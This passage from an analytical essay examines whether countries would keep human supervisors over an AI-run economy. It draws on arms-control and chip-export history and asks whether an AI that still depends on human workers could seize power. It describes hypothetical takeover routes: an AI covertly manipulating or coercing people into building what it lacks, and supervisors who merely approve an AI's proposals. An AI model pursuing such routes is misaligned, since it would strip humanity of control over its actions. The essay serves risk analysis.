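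This is a strong argument that somebody would build a heavily automated economy, but a weaker one that nobody would supervise it, because a country could let robots do the work and still keep people in charge. The pressure to remove those people depends on how much they slow growth. Suppose two countries with economies of equal size could each grow at Binder's rate of 0.59 a year. If supervision cut one country's growth rate by a tenth, its rival's economy would be about a third larger after five years. If supervision halved the rate, the rival's economy would be more than four times as large. A government might accept the smaller gap to keep control, but would be unlikely to accept the larger one if it feared a war.

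Past attempts to restrain dangerous technology have had mixed results. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed almost 2,700 of them, with each side inspecting the other. Anthropic cites this treaty as evidence that verification is possible, but adds that such arrangements took decades to build. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme after signing it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped create gene-edited babies. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and no industry has grown up around the practice.

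Restraint seems to work best when outsiders can see a violation and the violator gains little from it. The gains from an automated economy would be very large. Its mines and power stations would be hard to hide, but the absence of supervisors would be much harder to detect. An inspector would struggle to tell a control room whose staff make decisions from one whose staff approve whatever the AI proposes.

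Control over the supply of chips might make an agreement easier to enforce. The Dutch government has not let ASML sell its most advanced lithography machines to China. A few governments could in principle supply advanced chips only to countries that kept people in charge, so Binder is too quick to say that an automated economy could be built "almost anywhere". But Chinese companies have made fairly advanced chips with older machines, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the most advanced kind of machine, though it had not yet produced working chips. Export controls also would not restrain the countries that impose them, and they would stop working once a machine economy could make its own lithography equipment.

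### An AI that still needs people

An AI that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive, which gives some protection against extinction but much less against losing control, because an AI could hold power while people still did its essential physical work. Cotra adds that AI systems could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what the systems lacked, perhaps in secret. Paying people ordinary wages to build it might be enough, since builders rarely ask who the ultimate owner is.

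Human rulers have often depended on the people they controlled. In the late nineteenth century, about a thousand officials of the Indian Civil Service, nearly all of them British, administered a population of more than 200 million. They could not have replaced the Indians who grew the food, ran the offices and made up most of the army. That gave Indians great power in principle, but they could use it only if large numbers of them refused to cooperate at the same time.

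Workers who served an AI would face the same difficulty, and might not even know who they were working for. If only a thousand engineers could repair lithography machines, they might win concessions by striking. Ten million labourers following instructions through earpieces would find this much harder, because the AI could replace any of them.

Dependence also protects only the people the AI needs. If it relied on tens of millions of workers, it would have reason to look after them and the farmers who fed them, but that would leave out most of humanity. The protected group would shrink as robots improved, and the AI would have most reason to replace the workers who could stop it. Cotra therefore warns against waiting until an AI is obviously self-sufficient to put alignment and control measures in place.
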